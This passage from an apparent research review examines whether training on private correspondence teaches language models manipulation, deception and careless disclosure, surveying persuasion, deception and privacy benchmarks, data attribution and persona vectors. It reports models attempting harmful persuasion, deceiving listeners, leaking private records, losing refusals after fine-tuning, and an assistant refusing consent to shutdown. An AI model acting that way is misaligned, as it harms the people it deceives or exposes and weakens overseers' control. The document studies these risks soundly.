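The value of prompting for facts also seems to depend on the model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. In the first experiment, the prompt reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 percentage points and changed the effect of each of the other three models by less than 2 points.

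On one issue in that experiment, whether illegal immigrants should get in-state college tuition, conversations with the models raised support by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. But the videos lasted a minute at most, while the median conversation contained over 600 words from the model, so people in the AI groups also received more argument.

### Willingness to persuade people of harmful things

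Researchers cannot ethically measure whether a model succeeds in recruiting people to terrorism, but they can count how often it tries. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, built a test in which one model tries to persuade a simulated user and another judges whether its messages attempt persuasion. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) used 600 topics, from "cake is better than pie" to kidnapping for ransom. Even Claude 4 Opus, a relatively cautious model, attempted persuasion on about 30 per cent of the most harmful topics.

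Six months later, the organisation repeated the test on newer models (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*). GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 complied with almost none of the requests on clearly harmful topics. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost all of them, although the older Gemini 2.5 Pro had complied with 35 per cent.

Removing two sentences from the prompt, one of which told Gemini to persuade "as if your life depends on it", reduced its rate to 75 per cent. Letting it reason for longer reduced the rate from about 90 to about 25 per cent. The other two models' rates stayed near zero at every level of reasoning.

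Rates for successive releases of Gemini Pro rose and fell with no clear trend. Kowal and colleagues attribute low rates to deliberate post-training and testing, which is plausible because a developer can change both quickly. If they are right, the test mostly measures how well a developer has taught a model to refuse, and the original training text may have little effect on the score.

A model that refuses a request may still be able to carry it out. In the 2025 test, GPT-4o refused between 10 and 40 per cent of requests on clearly harmful topics. After the researchers fine-tuned it on harmful examples, it almost never refused. Post-training could similarly hide tactics learned from private correspondence, and later fine-tuning could bring them back. A company that fine-tunes an assistant on its own sales emails might bring them back by accident.

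The test is a limited measure of manipulation. It counts any attempt to persuade, including a calm argument for a harmful conclusion, and the prompt always asks for persuasion. A model that scores zero could still manipulate people, for example by using guilt to sell them software.

### Deception before and after post-training

Whether a model's existing habits persist depends on what post-training does to them. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama models released with and without post-training in four kinds of conversation: getting a buyer to view a house, giving nutrition advice, asking for a donation, and dividing items as in *Deal or No Deal?*. The listener was another language model that had no reason to suspect deception.

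The researchers measured how far the listener's beliefs moved away from the truth,

*M* = (‖*φ* − *b*ₙ‖ − ‖*φ* − *b*₀‖) / *n*,

where *φ* lists the true facts, *b*₀ and *b*ₙ are the listener's beliefs before and after the conversation, and *n* is the number of messages from the speaker. The bars mean adding up the differences over all the facts. Suppose that a house has no garage and that the buyer initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of one. If the seller writes "parking has never been a problem here" and the buyer's estimate rises to 90 per cent, this adds 0.4 to the total before dividing by *n*. The measure therefore captures deception even when every word is true. It correlated better with people's ratings of deceptiveness (0.79) than the four alternatives did, though the check used only 60 conversations.

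The table shows the scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, when the prompt did not ask for deception.

| Model | House viewing | Nutrition advice | Charity | Dividing items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before post-training | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, before post-training | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.31 |

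Post-training reduced deception in the conversations about nutrition and charity but increased it in the house viewings, where the larger model's score more than tripled. Abdulhai and colleagues write that post-trained models also often became more deceptive when dividing items, but in their table the smaller model's score fell and the larger model's stayed the same.

The increase in deception in the house viewings has more than one possible explanation. A model without post-training often fails to follow a task, and the researchers suggest that the larger one may not have engaged with the strategic side of selling. Post-training may have made it better at selling, and so better at deceiving, without making it more inclined to deceive.

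These figures show that a single multiplier is unlikely to fit every situation. If post-training can reduce deception in advice and increase it in sales, an archive of sales emails could affect one kind of conversation much more than another. The figures don't give a value for persistence, because nobody varied the models' training text.

Further training can reduce deception when it targets deception directly. Abdulhai and colleagues used reinforcement learning to penalise deception, as scored by the belief measure, in the house viewings. A small Llama model trained this way scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard post-trained version, a reduction of 77.6 per cent. Its task score was also lower, at 0.40 compared with 0.53, although the results varied widely between conversations. Fine-tuning on a filtered set of conversations reduced deception less, to 0.25, but left the task score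 almost unchanged at 0.52.

### Contextual integrity

A model can also harm someone by sharing true information with the wrong person. Confidentiality tests, unlike memorization tests, put private details in the model's inbox, files or memory and check whether it discloses them while doing a task.

Most of these tests use contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2004. It holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) lists four things that can break those norms: who passes the information on, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it is shared.

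Suppose Marta manages a team and has an AI assistant that reads her email and drafts replies. A client writes, "Daniel hasn't answered me for a week. Is he still on our account, and can I have the revised quote by Friday?" Marta's inbox contains the quote and a message from Daniel, who says he is having surgery, will be back on 3 March, and would rather people didn't know why he is away. A good reply attaches the quote and says that Daniel is away until 3 March and Marta is covering for him. A reply that adds "he's recovering from surgery" reveals what Daniel wanted kept private, even though it is true and sounds considerate.

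The same sentence could be appropriate in an email to the person who arranges Daniel's sick pay. A filter that blocks every mention of surgery would withhold information that person might need, but one that removes only names and numbers would still let the client learn about the surgery. The assistant has to work out what the recipient needs and what Daniel would expect.

Goel and Gurevych score such cases with two lists, items that the message must include and items it must leave out. For Marta's reply, the quote and the return date would be on the first list and the surgery on the second. The message leaks if it contains anything it should leave out. A model that refuses every task would never leak, so they also calculate

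leakage when engaged = leakage rate / (1 − refusal rate).

One tested agent leaked information in 18.8 per cent of scenarios but refused 41.9 per cent of them. It therefore leaked in 32.4 per cent of the scenarios it did not refuse (18.8 / 0.581).

### How often models disclose confidences

*Loyal Agents* (2026) reports that in ConfAIde, an early confidentiality test, GPT-4 revealed private information in inappropriate contexts 39 per cent of the time. A later test, PrivacyLens, used scenarios in which agents use tools such as email. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) reports that what models said about privacy norms in PrivacyLens differed from what they did when carrying out a task. A test that only asks a model whether a disclosure would be wrong could therefore miss disclosures the model would make during a task.

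*CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when an assistant remembers its users. The researchers gave models synthetic profiles with more than 100 attributes per person, each of which might be essential for one task and inappropriate for another. According to the abstract, leading models violated privacy norms for up to 69 per cent of attributes.

Work published in 2026 has mostly tested agents that use several applications. *CI-Work* (2026) covers workplace tasks. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on 936 tasks in simulated versions of Gmail, Slack, Salesforce and other services. In one task, a recruiter asks for an update on a job candidate, and an agent based on GPT-6 Astra finds a background check and includes the sensitive record, which nobody had asked for, in its message to the hiring manager.

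The table gives the range of results in four tests. Each rate is the share of cases with an inappropriate disclosure, though the definition of a case varies between tests.

| Test | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| *CI-Work* | 15.8% (DeepSeek-R1) | 50.9% (Grok-3) |
| Tamber and colleagues | 23.3% (GPT-5.5) | 74.6% (Qwen3-8B) |
| Goel and Gurevych | 13.7% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 98.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) |
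| Guo and colleagues | 32.5% (Claude Opus 5) | 94.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |

The researchers selected difficult cases, so these leak rates do not estimate how often assistants leak in everyday work. Guo and colleagues kept only tasks on which another agent had already leaked. Tamber and colleagues selected scenarios in much the same way, and Goel and Gurevych used a search procedure that favoured scenarios that produced leaks. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked in 41.4 per cent of Tamber and colleagues' scenarios, 79.3 per cent of Guo and colleagues' tasks and 98.3 per cent of Goel and Gurevych's scenarios. Comparisons between models within one test are more informative than any single rate.

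The software a model runs in also affects how often it leaks. Claude Opus 5 leaked in 32.5 per cent of tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, and in 43.6 per cent in OpenClaw, another agent program. Testing each task only once also understates the risk. When Guo and colleagues ran every task five times, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked at least once in 46.0 per cent of them.

The agents protected conventional secrets best. On average, they leaked 17.1 per cent of credit-card details and 29.4 per cent of US social security numbers, but 76.5 per cent of booking details and 84.7 per cent of personal preferences. The kinds of details they leaked most also tend to remain in an archive after scrubbing.

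People don't always agree on what counts as a leak. Tamber and colleagues collected 3,516 judgements from 599 people, and two people judging the same response agreed about 78 per cent of the time. Small differences between models could therefore depend on whose standards the judge applies.

### Training against disclosure, and towards it

Developers can train a model to disclose less. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on about 700 synthetic examples with different settings and norms substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure, with little loss of task performance. The reduction carried over to the PrivacyLens benchmark.

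Tamber and colleagues tested that method, called CI-RL, against two of their own. CI-RL checks a response for particular words it should or should not contain. Their first method rewards responses using a model trained to predict people's judgements. Their second gives a judging model the comments people wrote about earlier responses to the same scenario. The table shows how often each version of Qwen3-8B leaked something, left out something the recipient needed, or did neither.

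| Model | Leaked | Left out needed information | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no privacy training | 74.6% | 41.2% | 13.3% |
| After CI-RL | 42.9% | 54.2% | 25.7% |
| With the trained reward model | 46.8% | 59.3% | 18.4% |
| With people's comments | 41.2% | 48.8% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.5, for comparison | 23.3% | 18.3% | 63.2% |

All three methods greatly reduced leaks, but each made the model leave out needed information more often. In Marta's case, a model might learn to protect Daniel by not telling the client when he will be back. The method that used people's comments increased these omissions the least, but the model still gave a fully satisfactory response in only 28.1 per cent of cases.

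Training can also make a model worse at keeping confidences, even when the training text contains no breach of privacy. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) had a language model write two answers to each of 3,000 office requests. In one, the assistant asked before looking through the user's emails or files. In the other, it used whatever seemed relevant without asking, which was appropriate in that role. Models fine-tuned on the answers that didn't ask did 70.2 per cent worse on PrivacyLens, on average, while those fine-tuned on the answers that asked first lost less than 1.5 per cent.

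The researchers also fine-tuned two small OpenAI models on 3,000 examples from each of three existing datasets. Training on conversations about emotional experiences reduced the models' PrivacyLens accuracy by 24.3 and 20.4 per cent in relative terms, and training on customer-support conversations reduced it by 17.1 and 18.9 per cent. Training on school mathematics problems caused no measurable decline. The models trained on either kind of conversation still did about as well as before on tests of general knowledge and refusal of harmful tasks, so a developer who ran only those tests would not have noticed the decline.

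Of these studies, this one comes closest to comparing how different training texts affect confidentiality. Its result gives companies reason to test a model after fine-tuning it on service logs. But it does not isolate the effect of private text, because the support conversations were public exchanges on Twitter and crowdworkers wrote the emotional conversations for a dataset. Mathematics problems also differ from both kinds of conversation in almost every way. The result suggests that training on attentive, personal conversation can make a model less likely to keep information confidential, whether or not the conversation was private.

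Goel and colleagues also found that adding irrelevant personal details to the emotional conversations made the decline larger. Private messages contain many such details, so scrubbing them might protect confidentiality in two ways, by hiding the people in the archive and by giving the model fewer examples of irrelevant personal details. Nobody has yet tested the second effect on real correspondence.

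### Using these tests to compare training data

A high cue rate or leak rate has many possible causes. If an assistant tells the client about Daniel's surgery, it may have learned this from office emails in which colleagues discuss each other's health, or from similar discussions on public forums. Post-training may have rewarded it for complete answers, or the user's prompt may have asked for a full explanation. The message would be the same in each case. Comparing Claude with Gemini can't separate these causes, because the two models differ in training text, post-training and instructions.

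The two models in the proposed experiment would differ only in whether they were trained on private email or matched public text, so running the tests on both would separate the effect of the training text from the other causes.

To test manipulation, researchers could adapt DeepMind's conditions to a sales conversation and add a condition in which the model has no hidden goal. If models trained with and without private text differed only when they had a hidden goal, private text would have taught the model when to manipulate, as Cicero learned when to be abusive. A difference without a hidden goal would be more worrying for ordinary users. The tests should also include long exchanges with one person, which public text rarely contains.

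In a live conversation, a pushy message changes what the other person writes next, so the two models would soon be replying to different messages. One solution is to give both models the same unfinished conversations and compare only their next replies. Another is to assign many participants at random, as DeepMind did, which costs more but can also test whether the manipulation works.

Researchers testing confidentiality should record omissions and refusals as well as leaks. A model trained on chatty workplace messages might leak more simply because it writes more, and a model that writes very little might appear better at protecting confidential information than it is. Scenarios chosen because a third model leaked information in them would still be suitable, since they would make the test harder for both models being compared without favouring either.

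Testing both models before and after post-training would also give a direct estimate of how much of the difference between them persists, but only if the difference before post-training is clearly larger than chance would produce. If the model trained on public text uses a cue in 8.8 per cent of replies, researchers would need about 1,600 independent replies from each model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rate of 11.8 per cent in the other model at the 5 per cent significance level. Detecting a rate of 9.8 per cent would take about 13,200 replies from each. Replies in the same conversation tend to resemble one another, so the actual numbers needed would be higher. The disclosure tests are smaller, with 936 tasks. At a leak rate near 40 per cent, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 2.3 points if the results are independent, so the test would probably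 miss an effect of one or two points.

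## Tracing manipulative behaviour back to training documents

Data attribution estimates which training documents caused a particular model behaviour. Its results would support the claim about private correspondence only if private documents raised the probability of a manipulative reply more, per token, than matched public documents did.

Suppose a customer has not answered a quote, and the model has to write a reminder. Let *f* be the log-probability of a guilt-inducing reminder minus the log-probability of a plain one, averaged over many such prompts. Taking the difference matters because any sales text makes a model better at writing reminders in general, which raises both probabilities. For a group of documents *G*,

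effect per token = [*f*(model trained with *G*) − *f*(model trained without *G*)] / number of tokens in *G*.

### Retraining without a source

In the reference test, which follows this definition literally, a researcher trains a model, trains it again without one source, and compares the two. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) applied this test to grammar rather than manipulation. They trained five small models on Wikipedia sentences. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they removed 60,000 sentences that an attribution method had ranked as important and retrained each model with the same starting values and order of data. As a control, they instead removed 60,000 random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. Removing the high-ranked sentences reduced accuracy more than removing the random ones in every case, by a median of about 12 percentage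 points.

The same design could compare private emails with public sales pages. But Dai and colleagues needed about 250 training runs, which was practical only because their models had just 67 million parameters. For models the size of Tice and colleagues', a single pair of runs would cost about $70,000 and couldn't separate the effect of the text from random variation between runs. Five pairs would cost about $350,000, and even if all five differences went in the predicted direction, chance alone would produce that result one time in 32.

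Testing documents one at a time is not feasible. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026) describes an exact test of a single 194-token passage, which uses two pretraining runs that are bit-for-bit identical until one of them trains on the passage at step 200 of 9,536. Testing every email in an archive of 100 million this way would take 100 million such runs.

A model can also learn from a source even if removing that source would make no difference. If private emails and public advertising both contain false urgency, a model trained without one will learn the tactic from the other. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that the effects of removing a document, changing its weight and replacing one mixture of text with another are separate questions, and answering one does not settle the others. A company deciding whether to buy an archive needs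 to know the effect of adding it to the model's existing training data.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate the result of retraining without doing it. The idea comes from statistics in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to neural networks in 2017. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, applied it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. For a training document *z* and a model with parameters *θ*,

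influence of *z* on *f* = −∇*f*(*θ*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, *θ*).

*L*(*z*, *θ*) is the model's loss on the document. Its gradient, ∇*L*, lists how much the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly, so −∇*L* is the direction in which training on the document moves the parameters. ∇*f* lists how much each parameter affects the behaviour. *H*, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves as the parameters change. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the movement in directions that the rest of the data constrains tightly and enlarges it in directions that the data constrains weakly. A document has a high influence if it moves the parameters in a weakly constrained direction that makes the manipulative reply more likely.

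A hypothetical model with two parameters shows how to compare groups. Increasing either parameter by one unit raises *f* by one unit. The curvature is 10 for parameter 1, which much of the corpus depends on, and 1 for parameter 2. A document's influence on *f* is therefore one tenth of its push on parameter 1 plus its full push on parameter 2.

| Document | Tokens | Push on parameter 1 | Push on parameter 2 | Influence |
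|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private email A | 100 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Private email B | 100 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Private email C | 100 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Public sales page A | 500 | 8 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Public sales page B | 500 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Public sales page C | 500 | 1 | −0.1 | 0 |

The private emails have a total influence of 0.6 over 300 tokens, or 2.0 per thousand tokens. The public sales pages have 1.5 over 1,500 tokens, or 1.0 per thousand. The emails therefore contribute twice as much to the manipulative behaviour per token, but the sales pages contribute more per document (0.5 against 0.2). Without the curvature, the influence is the sum of the two pushes, and the sales pages contribute slightly more per token, at 8.8 per thousand against 8.0.

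The exact Hessian is far too large to compute. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it would have 49 billion billion entries, so researchers approximate it. Grosse and colleagues do this partly by treating each layer of the network as independent of the others.

Scoring whole sources instead of single documents adds further error. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes scoring a source by the average influence of up to five representative documents. If 6 per cent of an archive's emails were manipulative, five emails picked at random would include none of them 73 per cent of the time. Adding up the scores of every document doesn't fully solve the problem because, as Matlin and colleagues note, the sum does not equal the effect of the group. The ten-thousandth guilt-tripping email may add almost nothing to what a model has learned from the others, even though each one, scored separately,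 gets the same small score.

### Influence and resemblance

An exact-match search can find text that a model has copied, but not the source of a tactic that the model expresses in new words. A search for similar wording would find a little more, such as other reminders containing "I was surprised not to hear back", whether or not they affected the model.

Dai and colleagues found that removing the 60,000 sentences whose vocabulary best matched their test questions did less damage than removing the influential sentences. For the five grammatical phenomena with enough examples to test, even removing 60,000 sentences that directly showed the grammar being tested did less damage. If manipulation works the same way, the emails that teach a model to use guilt might not be the ones a reader would recognise as using it.

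Influence functions can also return text that merely resembles the output. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) traced a fine-tuned model's violent advice about revenge, which also mentioned identity checks and free speech law. The influential training examples were about legal terms, tax relief and cooking. When the researchers instead measured influence on a pattern inside the model that tracks malice, rather than on the wording of the reply, they got examples about oppression, crime and conspiracy theories. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) retrained small models on controlled splits of their data and found that influential examples were relevant on average but did not always have the property under study. Finding no manipulation in the top ten documents therefore doesn't show whether the method has worked.

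### From facts to behaviour

Early attribution research mostly traced facts, where a person can check whether a document contains the answer. Grosse and colleagues also looked at behaviour, including a reply in which an early version of Anthropic's assistant refused to consent to being shut down, saying it enjoyed living and learning. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential training passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the reply but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, they were mostly science fiction, including a scene where a ship's computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay. Another passage described a man close to death in a desert.

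The researchers found no near-copies of the reply in the training text and concluded that the model was imitating at an abstract level. The desert passage contains no AI, yet it apparently contributed to how a model behaves as an AI assistant, so other text about people, including correspondence, may do the same. Influence was also spread over many passages, which suggests that no small set of emails would explain a habit.

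In 2024, Laura Ruis and colleagues reported that the documents that most influenced a model's answers to factual questions often contained the answer, while those that most influenced its mathematical reasoning mostly showed how to carry out a similar procedure. Pressuring a customer is more like carrying out a procedure than recalling a fact, so the documents that most influence it probably show how to do something similar.

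Grosse and colleagues also found that a training document's influence fell to near zero when the order of its key phrases was reversed, so that text matching the model's reply came before text matching the prompt. Many email programs produce this order by putting the newest message at the top and quoting the older one below it. A model may therefore learn less about how to respond from such a thread than from the same thread in chronological order. The researchers caution, though, that influence functions describe only small changes around a finished model and could miss things it learns over a full training run.

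They also scored only the pretrained model, although the assistant had been fine-tuned, and searched only a fraction of its training text. More recent work has tested its results by retraining. *Small edits, large models* (2026) examined 125 edits that a group of volunteers made to Wikipedia in a campaign about animal welfare. Influence estimates, a retrieval method and a fine-tuning experiment all indicated that the edits changed what models wrote about animal welfare but not about unrelated topics. So attribution can detect a small, real source of text, at least when the source and the behaviour share a subject, but manipulation is not tied to any particular subject.

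Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, came closer to that problem by studying emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, then measured its answers to 44 questions, many on unrelated subjects. To define the behaviour, they contrasted the model's harmful answers with its harmless ones, much as *f* does above. They then tried different ways of removing a fifth of the examples, and retrained the model 12 times for each.

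| Examples removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None, or a random fifth | about 45% |
| The most influential fifth | about 40% |
| The least influential fifth | almost 55% |

All the examples were bad advice, so the differences come from how much the model learned from each one. The influential examples tended to be overconfident and plainly wrong, but the influence scores predicted the results of retraining better than ratings of these qualities did. In another test, where half the examples were good advice, a safety classifier separated the good from the bad almost perfectly. The influence scores separated them less well but were at least as useful for deciding which examples to remove. Similarly, an accurate count of the manipulative cues in an archive could be a poor guide to what a model would learn from it.

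### Disagreement and error

Influence scores depend on the model. When Paulo and colleagues retrained the same model with a different random seed, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Correlations between different models were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars and sometimes negative for career and educational advice. Another model's scores were still somewhat useful for filtering OLMo's data, but less so than OLMo's own scores.

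Attribution results also depend on the method. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods that use gradients, a model's internal activity, text embeddings or shared words. Methods of the same kind agreed moderately about which examples mattered. Agreement between kinds was low and varied with the task, though it changed little from one model to another. A finding that private emails have more influence than public pages would therefore need to hold under several methods or be confirmed by retraining the model.

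Some tracing methods use the whole course of training instead of only the finished model. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that these methods usually assume a simpler update rule than AdamW, the one developers use. They checked the estimates by leaving an example out of one update and rerunning the rest of training. For GPT-2 at a low learning rate, accounting for AdamW raised the correlation between estimated and actual effects from 0.48 to 0.84. For Llama 3.2 1B at the highest learning rate they tried, the correlation rose only from 0.16 to 0.28.

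The remaining error grew with the learning rate and with the amount of training that followed the example. An archive added in the last stage of training should therefore be easier to trace than one mixed in at the start. This is convenient because text added late also tends to have a larger effect.

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) works backwards from a sentence the model has written. The method makes two altered copies of the model, one more likely to write the sentence and one less likely, and compares each training passage's loss under the two. A large difference marks the passage as influential. In a test of tracing style in a small corpus of literature, removing the passages this method chose and retraining raised the loss on the original sentences more than removing those chosen by three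 rival methods. Style is closer to manipulation than facts are, but the retraining check covered only four sentences. The score also ignores the direction of the difference, so an email that makes a guilt trip more likely could receive the same score as one that makes it less likely. The method would need to change before it could compare private with public text.

Retraining remains the standard for judging all these methods, and researchers share results so that they can do less of it. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) reuses the published losses of 100 versions of GPT-2, each trained on half of the same text. A good method should predict which halves lead to a low loss on a given passage. No shared set of losses exists for models trained on private correspondence, and releasing one would require either publishing the messages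 or trusting whoever held them.

Matlin and colleagues argue that attribution should be judged by whether it improves decisions about pretraining data. A ranking of documents applies only to the training run that produced it. A general property, such as "reminders that follow an unanswered message raise the cue rate", would be more useful to a developer because it can be tested on the next archive. Matlin and colleagues add that any such rule should have to outperform less resource-intensive ways of choosing data when both use the same total resources, including those used to find the rule. They report no experiments, so it is still unknown whether attribution can pass that test.

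Coalson and colleagues (2025) traced toxic output in a small Pythia model to its training documents and found that penalising selected tokens reduced toxicity more than removing whole documents. Dropping the most influential 10 per cent of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10 per cent. Dropping half reduced it by 33 per cent but left the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text. Penalising about 2 per cent of tokens cut toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10. In an email archive, the equivalent might be to penalise one guilt-inducing sentence and keep the rest of the thread.

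### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks a trait, such as sycophancy or a willingness to harm people. To find one, researchers prompt the model to show the trait and then to show its opposite, record the activity while it writes, and subtract one average from the other:

*v* = average activity with the trait − average activity without it.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers can produce the prompts used to make a trait's vector from a plain description of the trait. In principle, someone could therefore make a vector for guilt-tripping. Adding the vector to the model's activity as it writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

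Runjin Chen and colleagues, who introduced persona vectors in 2025, also used them to score training data before any training takes place. For a prompt *x* and a training reply *y*, the score is

*v* · [*a*(*x*, *y*) − *a*(*x*, *y*′)],

where *a* is the model's average activity on a reply and *y*′ is the reply the model would write by itself. If an archive contains a guilt-inducing reminder where the model would have written a plain one, the score is high. If the model would have used guilt anyway, the score is near zero, since there is little left to learn. Chen and colleagues applied this to LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million real conversations with chatbots, and found that models fine-tuned on high-scoring conversations showed more of the trait than models fine-tuned on random ones.

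Kowal and colleagues showed mathematically that this score roughly approximates an influence function. It is also much faster to compute, taking 142 seconds to score 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for influence functions. A simpler version that leaves out *y*′ took 57 seconds.

They tried these methods on OpenAssistant, a collection of more than 10,000 assistant-style conversations written by people, of which 2 to 3 per cent are toxic. Fine-tuning a model on the English conversations raised its score on a test of conversational ability from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5 per cent of data that the simplest method rated safest produced the same conversational ability with an evil score of 0.8. These differences in evil score are small, and "evil" is a much broader trait than manipulation. The fast methods did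 badly when the training text was far removed from the trait. The simplest one sometimes failed completely to identify the harmful examples in a set of flawed mathematics solutions. A polite email that relies on an old favour to persuade could be just as hard to identify.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) used a related technique to look for the sources of such traits in public text. They fine-tuned four open models on bad advice and found that this strengthened internal features related to manipulation, deception and sarcasm. They then searched a million web documents for those that activated the harmful features most. These included descriptions of fictional villains, accounts of coercive control, opinionated blog posts and adult advertising with urgent calls to action.

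Public text evidently contains plenty of material that activates these features. But the search included no private correspondence for comparison, and the researchers describe their attribution as correlational. They also had to use a substitute corpus because the models' training text is secret.

They then fine-tuned models on the documents they had found. Models trained on the human-written text rarely gave coherent harmful answers, even when it had been lightly edited into prompts and replies. The highest rate was 4.6 per cent, in a model that was incoherent nearly a third of the time. When a language model wrote new prompts and replies based on the same documents, the rate reached 10.4 per cent, with far less incoherence. Nobody has tested this on correspondence, but raw email might have as little effect as the web pages did. If a company has a model rewrite its email archive into training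 examples, partly to protect privacy, the rewriting could make any manipulation in the archive easier to learn.

### Traits that form early

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) looks for persona vectors in copies of OLMo-3 7B saved at 17 points during pretraining. Its "evil" persona uses deception to harm or manipulate people. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 per cent of pretraining, and the evil vector was about as effective after 12 billion tokens as it ever became. Vectors from these early copies could still steer the fully post-trained model, although preference training made the evil persona harder to bring out.

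This suggests that a model needs only a small sample of ordinary training text to represent a manipulative character. If a company archive came late in training, the model would already represent such a character by then.

Early formation doesn't identify the source, however. Developers usually shuffle their data, so the first 0.22 per cent contains roughly the same mixture as the rest. If emails made up 0.14 per cent of a corpus, as Enron's do in the Pile, the first 12 billion tokens would include about 17 million tokens of email. Training on later text also kept refining the vectors. The earliest ones had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 would mean the same direction. The existence of a direction is also weak evidence of how often a model will behave manipulatively. A model that can represent a manipulative salesman may almost never write like one until fine-tuning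 on a sales archive makes it do so more often.

### Open corpora and closed archives

Tracing a behaviour to training documents requires both the model's parameters and its training text. Researchers have both for the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, and *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) has broken down influence in these models by the source of the text. Someone could extend this to manipulation by comparing the influence of the Enron emails with that of public text in the Pile. The Pile's comments from the Hacker News forum and logs of public chats about the Ubuntu operating system resemble email in form but not in subject, so the match would be loose. The private text would all come from one company around 2000, and the models are small, old and not assistants.

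Larger open corpora don't help much, because they consist mainly of web pages. Archives of sales threads, support tickets and years of workplace chat would make a good test, but they are going to developers that don't publish their training text or, in most cases, their models' parameters. Researchers also can't assume that results from an open model apply to a closed one, because influence scores differ so much between models trained on the same examples. Unlike Google, outside researchers will have neither the Spirit archive nor the parameters of any model Google trains on it.
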